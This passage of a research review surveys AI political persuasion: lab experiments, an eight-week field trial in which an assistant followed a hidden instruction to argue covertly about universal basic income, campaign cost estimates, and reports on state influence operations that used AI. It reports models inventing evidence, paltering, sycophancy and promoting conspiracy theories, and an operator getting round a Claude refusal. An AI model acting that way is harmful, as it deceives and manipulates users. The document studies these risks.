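- Using the reward model with open-weight models lowered the share by 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers then estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalisation. Such an agent would move the average person 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The study's average condition produced about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

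The study gives little support to the idea that the falsehoods themselves were persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones had no detectable extra effect. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, suggests that the inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims, since an agent under pressure to produce them may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

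The researchers also told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication helps persuasion.

More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the open-weight models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and barely changed persuasiveness. The trade-off appears when someone pushes a model to persuade without also rewarding accuracy, as a campaign that measures only changes in opinion would.

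### Whom to address, what to say and how to adapt

Fears about AI persuasion often centre on tailoring, partly because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for claims about its use of personal data in the 2016 US election and Brexit referendum. Tailoring can mean microtargeting, which is choosing beforehand whom to address or which message to send them. It can also mean adapting to what people say during a conversation, which requires no personal data in advance.

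Whom an AI agent addresses could matter a good deal. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories and estimated the difference in people's beliefs after the two kinds of conversation. The difference was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter.

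Many of the traits that campaigns usually know did not help predict who would be persuaded in these experiments. Political identification, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with susceptibility, and education had only a modest one. People with more trust in AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Voter files contain neither trait, though AI companies know who their frequent users are.

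An operator can also target people by their existing opinions. In the *Science* study, opponents of a position moved furthest toward it, partly because someone who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale has more room to rise than someone who starts at 80. But if the operator wants signatures, supporters may be the better audience, since in the petition experiments signing rose mostly among people who already agreed with the cause.

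In a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personalising messages added about a fifth as much persuasion as instructing the model to use information, which required no personal data. In some conversations, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In others, they trained models on this information and nine personal and political details, such as age, gender and party, or gave it all to the reward model. When pooled, these methods added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation. No single method added more than 1 point.

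An experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, also from 2025, seems to contradict this. In it, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Dalmiere and colleagues report that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had a success rate of 64.4%, and 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human debater without such information. Both figures express the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. The 64.4% is how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater, leaving out ties, and not the share of people whose minds it changed.

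Dalmiere and colleagues convert odds ratios (*OR*) into standard deviations with the formula

*d* = ln(*OR*) × √3/π,

which gives 0.33 for this result. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the gain of 0.43 points in the *Science* study is less than 0.02 standard deviations. The two headline figures therefore differ by a factor of almost twenty.

Most of this gap probably comes from what each study compared. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a person without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared AI that had the data with AI that didn't. Salvi's experiment also included debates in which GPT-4 had no personal data. In those debates it had no statistically reliable lead over people, which suggests that the data did help. But the experiment divided 900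 people among several conditions, so its estimate of the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data is imprecise. The *Science* study provides a better estimate of what a short profile adds to an AI conversation, which is about 5% more persuasion.

Personalisation may do more for static messages, because they can't otherwise adjust to their reader. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four experiments, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages that ChatGPT matched to readers' preferences were more influential than unmatched ones. In their own study, they personalised every AI-written text, but the ones by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

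An agent with no profile still learns about people from what they say, so the gain of 0.43 points is what a profile adds to an agent that can already adapt. How much the adaptation itself contributes is harder to determine. The advantage of conversation over a static message includes the effect of adaptation, but a nine-minute conversation also takes more time and can contain more claims than a 200-word message. A cleaner test would show some participants a conversation that the AI had held with someone else.

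Sycophancy is one form of adaptation that may matter less than people fear. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Nearly all the conversations contained sycophancy, defined as reinforcing the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it. It affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with whether they changed their minds. However, the study could easily have missed an effect because it had few conversations without sycophancy for comparison.

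In the same experiment, a version of GPT-4o that was not told to take a side also moved opinions in a pro-feminist direction. When the researchers assigned the model a side, it was more effective arguing the pro-feminist one. A model's default leanings may therefore make it more persuasive for some causes than for others, regardless of its operator's instructions.

The profiles in the *Science* study also contained much less information than an assistant could store from months of conversations. Its records might include what its user fears, whom they trust and which arguments have worked on them before. The small effect of a few personal details doesn't show that these records would be of little use. People may also come to trust an assistant they have used for months, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of its memory from that of familiarity.

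*The As-If Machine (2026)* studies tailoring that goes a little further than demographic profiles. It reports that personalised what-if stories made distant policy risks feel closer, in experiments on science funding and satellite cybersecurity. But the researchers compared these stories with a vignette by an expert and with unrelated interactive fantasies, such as meeting a celebrity. Both differ from the stories in more than personalisation, so personalisation may not explain the effect. A risk can also feel closer without changing anyone's view of what to do about it.

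### Arguing for false conclusions

If AI persuades by supplying facts, true conclusions may have an advantage, because there is more evidence for them. Experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories made this seem more likely. *Just the Facts* (2026) attributes the effect to counterevidence and finds that it doesn't depend on people deferring to the AI. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, belief fell by 10.7 points even among those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to emerging theories.

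Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether the same method works in reverse. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Each participant then chatted with a model that argued either for or against the theory. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale, and how many of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

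| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and both versions raised belief in them roughly as much as they lowered it. Claude, Grok and Gemini, which were explicitly allowed to invent evidence, also strongly raised and lowered belief. People can't check a dozen claims during a conversation, so an invented claim can persuade them as well as a true one.

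GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points as a result. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but an operator who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can choose a model that is more likely to comply.

Telling GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model no longer argued for the theory, often because it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. So very roughly a third of the standard model's effect depended on being allowed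 to use inaccurate arguments.

The remaining two thirds are in some ways more worrying. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call the technique paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Someone promoting the theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals could accurately say that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens, that cloud seeding exists and that some aircraft trails last for hours. A fact-checker checking each claim separately would find nothing to correct.

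When models could say anything, they argued for false conclusions about as persuasively, on average, as for true ones. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it was much more persuasive when arguing for true conclusions. There is little sign that individual false claims persuade better than true ones. Of the three willing models in the last experiment, Gemini made the highest share of false claims and raised belief the least, while Claude made the lowest share and raised belief the most, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. Making things up probably helps mainly when an agent has to defend a position that lacks enough real evidence.

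True conclusions had other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Correction also reversed the effect of false claims. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard and reached everyone. Fact-checkers can't count on any of these conditions outside an experiment.

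Debunking and promoting a theory differed most in how they affected what people were willing to repeat. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After conversations promoting the theory, it rose by at most 8.8 points for any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may hesitate to post claims that could embarrass them, even ones they have come to find plausible. However, the posts were never published, and all the participants started out undecided, so the result may not apply to committed believers, who are more likely to spread such theories.

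## How much of the effect survives in ordinary use?

Very little of the laboratory effect seems to survive when an assistant slips its arguments into conversations about other things. In an eight-week field experiment, this stealth persuasion moved opinions about a tenth as far as a single overt conversation did. But few people will talk politics with a campaign's chatbot, which limits how many people overt persuasion can reach.

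### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The best evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (November 2026). They built an AI assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled, and 3,160 of them entered the main experiment.

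For the first four weeks, all participants used an ordinary version of the assistant so they would become familiar with it. They could import their preferences from any AI they already used, and the researchers paid them to do weekly tasks such as planning a trip. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks and paid everyone $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations:

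- **Stealth (1,422 people).** A hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt (632 people).** These people also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their view of UBI.

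The hidden instruction was mild. When a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, the assistant was to mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was not to mention UBI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday talk about work and money offers many chances to mention it.

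At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved them toward the side the AI argued for, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share taking the AI's side on a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

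The stealth effect is barely statistically significant, and only on a preregistered one-sided test for movement in the intended direction. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect.

The tenfold difference probably overstates the advantage of an overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas much of the stealth group's exposure was days or weeks old when its effect was measured. If the overt effect had faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as in some earlier experiments, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the stealth effect. The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

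### Why the effect was small

Many people in the stealth group never received the message. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of them had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered UBI. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks.

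A mention of UBI was not always an argument, since the assistant sometimes hedged. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assistant argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction could only affect people who heard such an argument, the effect on those people was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla estimate the effect at 0.068, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. So limited reach roughly halved the effect, but even the people reached moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation.

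Part of the remaining gap is probably due to how little the assistant said about UBI. In a typical stealth conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The effect probably also faded with time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose stealth conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, but 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This comparison is only suggestive, because the groups depend on how people happened to use the assistant.

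The AI models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test on Prolific, a single conversation about universal basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which participants could choose instead.

An earlier test on the same platform helps separate the effect of hiding the persuasion from the effect of the subject rarely coming up. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and fell to a statistically insignificant 0.03 by the end of the study. A hidden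 instruction can therefore work reasonably well once people are discussing the subject, which suggests that stealth persuasion is a bigger risk for users who bring up the subject themselves.

The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities they would give the assistant to persuade them. The effect was no larger in the top third than in the bottom third, even though the top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third.

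This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. The stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations each, and nobody in the experiment had them anywhere near daily. If every conversation had added the same amount, the top third's extra conversation would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

### What users noticed

The hidden instruction changed what people thought of the assistant more than what they thought of UBI. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on feeling biased. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it. These differences were all small, between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. By comparison, the overt chatbot was rated 1.55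 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on trying to persuade.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that a company attempting this could drive away some of its customers. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The differences are barely significant after correction for the number of questions asked, and the stealth group trusted the assistant and used it about as much as everyone else. But the researchers were paying people to hold ten conversations a week, so usage figures could hardly show whether dissatisfied customers would have left.

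Pushing harder would probably make the assistant less pleasant to use. The researchers took 437 opening messages that had led the assistant to mention UBI and generated new replies to them under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the new ones.

### How another operator might do better or worse

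Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it normally is. UBI is an obscure issue with supporters in both parties, so few participants had a political identity at stake. The payments kept people talking, and the added news story and suggested questions steered them toward the economy. An operator trying to change votes in a presidential race would probably achieve less.

Other features of the experiment reduced the effect. A less cautious operator could raise the subject more often and argue at greater length. It could also give the assistant slanted sources or use a model post-trained for persuasion, unlike the one in this experiment. Participants had used the assistant for only a month when the persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

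The stealth effect was also larger when the assistant argued for UBI to opponents (0.057 standard deviations) than when it argued against UBI to supporters (0.022). Arguments for UBI were easier to work in, and the assistant's arguments against it often began by conceding the policy's benefits. The overt conversation moved supporters more than it moved opponents, so supporters were not harder to persuade.

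The result is therefore good evidence about one restrained instruction on one issue. It does not establish an upper limit on the effect of stealth persuasion, especially on subjects that users ask about directly.

### The case that exposure matters more than persuasiveness

A message's total influence is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that reach varies much more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. A widely seen message of ordinary persuasiveness will therefore usually have more total influence than a highly persuasive one that few people see. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this point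 applies to the result of their study of champion debaters and canvassers.

Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that attention is hard to get. People are already saturated with political messages, tend to distrust them, and find reasons to dismiss information from sources they dislike. Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way and worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news media will erode trust in those institutions.

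Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk of AI-generated content may lie in its scale, speed and coordination, even if each message has only a modest effect. But an operator who publishes a thousand times as many posts doesn't get a thousand times as many readers, because the posts compete for the same attention. Volume helps most in creating a synthetic consensus, where the number of posts makes a view look widely held.

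The field experiment mostly supports Tadepalli's view that the laboratory results don't carry over. It did find a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, but measuring an effect that small took a randomised trial with thousands of people, and nobody would notice it by watching an election.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of getting people to talk with a political chatbot. They used three methods to recruit people and assumed that each conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points a month later, as in their survey experiment.

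| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

A conventional video ad on YouTube costs an estimated $100 per persuaded voter. The video had a lasting effect of 5 points in the experiment, but participants had been told to watch it carefully, which few people do with a YouTube ad. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in real life and used the lowest answer, 1%. That leaves 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, and each view costs about 5 cents at 2024 election prices.

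The chatbot's apparent advantage depends almost entirely on this choice. If a fraction *d* of the video's effect survives, the cost per persuaded voter is

$0.05 / (0.05 × *d*) = $1/*d*.

The video's cost is $100 if it keeps 1% of its experimental effect, but about $7 if it keeps 14%, the median expert's answer. It becomes cheaper than any of the chatbots once it keeps more than about 2%. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. People who choose to chat probably pay more attention than people waiting for an ad to end, so the chatbot's effect should shrink less. But the researchers found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than the survey participants had. Their figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

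A campaign could also buy only a limited number of conversations. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters, even with the severe 1% discount.

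### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

A campaign wouldn't have to recruit anyone if people were already discussing politics with their AI assistants. Most of the public data on this comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

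*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Claude data from April and May by the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics was the main subject of about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May but barely changed in states that voted later.

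The November rise was much larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, but people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures.

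NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. Several other voters told NPR they use chatbots for races that get little news coverage.

A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. In the field experiment, people in the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each, so an assistant that raised UBI in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of the group. Election talk is probably spread less evenly across users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla expect it to come mostly from politically engaged people, whose views are the hardest to change.

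That is reassuring about presidential candidates but less so about judges and ballot measures. Even an engaged voter may know nothing about a county judge, and someone who asks an assistant about one gives it a chance to persuade them, which was hard to find in the stealth experiment. If AI persuasion begins to affect elections, these contests seem a likely place for it to start.

### A worked estimate

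Suppose a campaign advertises its chatbot to 1,000,000 people. All the inputs here are hypothetical, although some are close to measured values:

- 1% of them hold a conversation, which makes 10,000 conversations. In the paid Meta trial it was 0.9%.
- The conversation raises the share who support the campaign's candidate by 10 percentage points, a net gain of 1,000 people.
- 40% of those switches last until the election, which leaves 400 votes.

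At about $3.70 per conversation, roughly what the Meta trials cost, the campaign would pay $37,000, or a little over $90 per vote.

The four inputs multiply together, so doubling any of them doubles the result. How much each input matters therefore depends on how far it could realistically move. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Votes | High value | Votes |
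|---|---|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 100,000 | 40 | 10,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Share who hold a conversation | 0.1% | 40 | 10% | 4,000 |
| Extra share who switch | 2 points | 80 | 20 points | 800 |
| Share of switches that last | 15% | 150 | 100% | 1,000 |

These ranges are judgements. A lasting share of 15% is about what remained five to ten months after the debater experiments, and 100% would apply if the chatbot talked to people just before they voted. But the two inputs that determine exposure can each change the result a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for persuasiveness and about sevenfold for persistence. A campaign with a mediocre chatbot would therefore beat one with a superb chatbot if it had a much larger audience.

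If a million voters used an assistant as heavily as the participants in the stealth experiment did, and a hidden instruction moved their votes by the 1 percentage point measured for the monthly payment, it would gain 10,000 votes. That is 25 times as many as the advertised chatbot gained, from a far weaker form of persuasion. But the interval around that estimate runs from a loss of 16,000 votes to a gain of 37,000, the issue was unusually easy, and only someone who controls a popular assistant could try this.

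These totals leave out the opposing campaign and whatever people would have seen otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion. If the 10,000 people who chatted would otherwise have met a canvasser, the campaign gained fewer than 400 votes.

In most elections 400 votes would not change who won, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If all 400 had moved from Bush to Al Gore, the margin would have changed by 800 and Gore would have won the state. Small effects can therefore matter, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla say of their own result. But campaigns rarely know in advance which races will be that close, so a campaign that relied on effects this small would have to pay for them in many places where they made no difference.

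## How have covert influence operations used AI?

Covert influence operations have mostly used AI to write and translate posts, invent people and news outlets, and do office work. An AI held sustained private conversations with real people in only one documented political case. Most operations reached few readers, and the exceptions usually had a radio station, a news site or a popular account to carry their material.

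Most of the recent cases come from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. A company can see what an operator asks its model to do, but it often loses track of the output once it leaves the platform. The evidence is therefore much better on what the AI did than on who saw the output.

### How investigators grade reach

Investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published. It has six categories, based on how far an operation's material spreads:

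1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms but stays among the operation's own accounts and followers, or it spreads to new communities on a single platform.
3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

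The scale measures where material travels, not how many people see or believe it, so a higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) places two operations at the low end of Category Four because news sites published their articles. One of them defended an alleged Russian cult leader in custody in Argentina, and its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The report places an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar in Category Three, although one of the operation's posts on X got over 150,000 views and Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

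### The Russian bot farm of 2024

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, a set of fake accounts that software creates and operates. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had led its development from 2022. In 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and funding, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a group that had access to the bot farm.

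The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) explains how the software worked. An operator chose a type of persona, and Meliorator filled in the location, politics and biography and added an AI-generated profile photo. The operator could then assign actions such as liking, sharing or commenting to one persona or a whole group. Some accounts had full profiles and did most of the posting, while others were almost blank and mainly liked things.

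Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally did not, because it would have had to reply in real time. The public replies were crude. One account posing as an American answered a candidate's posts about Ukraine with a video of Vladimir Putin justifying Russia's actions there. Neither agency published audience figures, and X had already suspended many of the accounts.

### A network for hire

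Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator that ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, based on the client's politics, and to write the comments in the appropriate language.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though this could mean only liking a post. The operator promoted moderate political views over a long period rather than trying to go viral, and none of the posts did. The clients' messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that any government was involved.

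### What GoLaxy did and what it promised

In August 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson revealed internal papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). In the papers, GoLaxy promotes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would follow public debates, profile the people taking part and quickly produce counter-messages.

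Goldstein and Benson took the papers as proof that a new kind of propaganda had arrived. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". In a passage quoted under Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, they added that GoLaxy's AI personas can appear to hold a conversation. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Benson says that cost and human labour no longer limit how far propaganda can reach.

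The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) also reviewed the papers and was more cautious. The table shows how much support each main claim has.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| GoLaxy works for Chinese intelligence and security agencies | Its papers and former US officials. The company denies any government affiliation. |
| It profiles politicians in Taiwan and the United States | Its papers. The company says it doesn't specially collect data on US officials. |
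| It ran campaigns about Covid policy and Hong Kong | Its papers. The company denies working on Hong Kong. |
| GoPro wrote and spread tailored propaganda automatically | Only the company's description of what the system can do. |
| The campaigns changed opinions | Only the company's claim of "certain political effects". |

Data collection is the best-documented part of GoLaxy's work. Taipei Times (2026) describes a database of Taiwanese political figures, including President William Lai, that records their careers, homes, religion and party ties. GoLaxy also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, but former officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

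GoLaxy's campaigns look fairly ordinary. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, apparently to little effect. In its Hong Kong campaign, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions among voters.

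Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of this work predates today's language models. GoLaxy's public platform has since begun using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and the company may now be able to do what it advertised. But as a contractor seeking government money, it had a strong incentive to exaggerate. The papers are good evidence that a company close to the Chinese state gathers data for influence work, but they contain little evidence that its AI personas have ever talked to anyone.

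### Chinese and Russian operations that used ChatGPT

The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* examines the larger commercial industry that GoLaxy belongs to, which has ties to Chinese military and intelligence units. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations, the first probably run by another private company whose clients include provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write short comments, create images and add text to existing pictures, which they posted on X beside links to real news stories. They also used it to write code for managing the accounts and to polish their work reports.

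These operators also had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, in which they posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States. They hoped to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's failings. OpenAI does not report any reply.

The second operation criticised US tariffs and technology policy in comments and cartoons. Its instructions were to show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. OpenAI could not identify the institution behind them. It put the activity in Category One and found that most posts drew little or no engagement.

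OpenAI is not a neutral observer, since it depends on data centres and accounts connected to the second operation had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. Americans were already complaining about electricity prices. The investigation shows that Chinese operators joined this debate, but it does not show that they noticeably influenced it.

A Russian operation put more effort into looking respectable. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that it had copied 34 of them, sometimes crediting the wrong author. The institute also published an index of national sovereignty that presented Russia favorably.

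ChatGPT played a small part in the operation. The operators used it to write promotional posts and replies to real people on Substack, usually to ask them to follow the institute. ChatGPT did not write the website's articles or country reports. Most posts got few views, but the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three.

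The fullest evidence on a state programme comes from a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and thousands of fake accounts. The teams mostly used AI models they ran themselves, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing.

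In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead without its help. Most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

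| Who ran it | What Claude did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, linked to the influence arm of the mercenary group Wagner | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news for about 70 fake outlets | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Built tools to profile Malaysian voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
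| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Wrote and translated articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | Three |
| One supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League party | Invented Bengali news stories in batches | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist, profiled Iranians and wrote posts | Two |
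| One operator in Kenya | Wrote pro-government tweets, 50 at a time | One |
| An operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Wrote reports, UN testimony and files on critics | Three |

The operation in the Central African Republic did well because it had a radio station, which Wagner had founded in 2017. The operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into items that read as if a local journalist had written them, and to help score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

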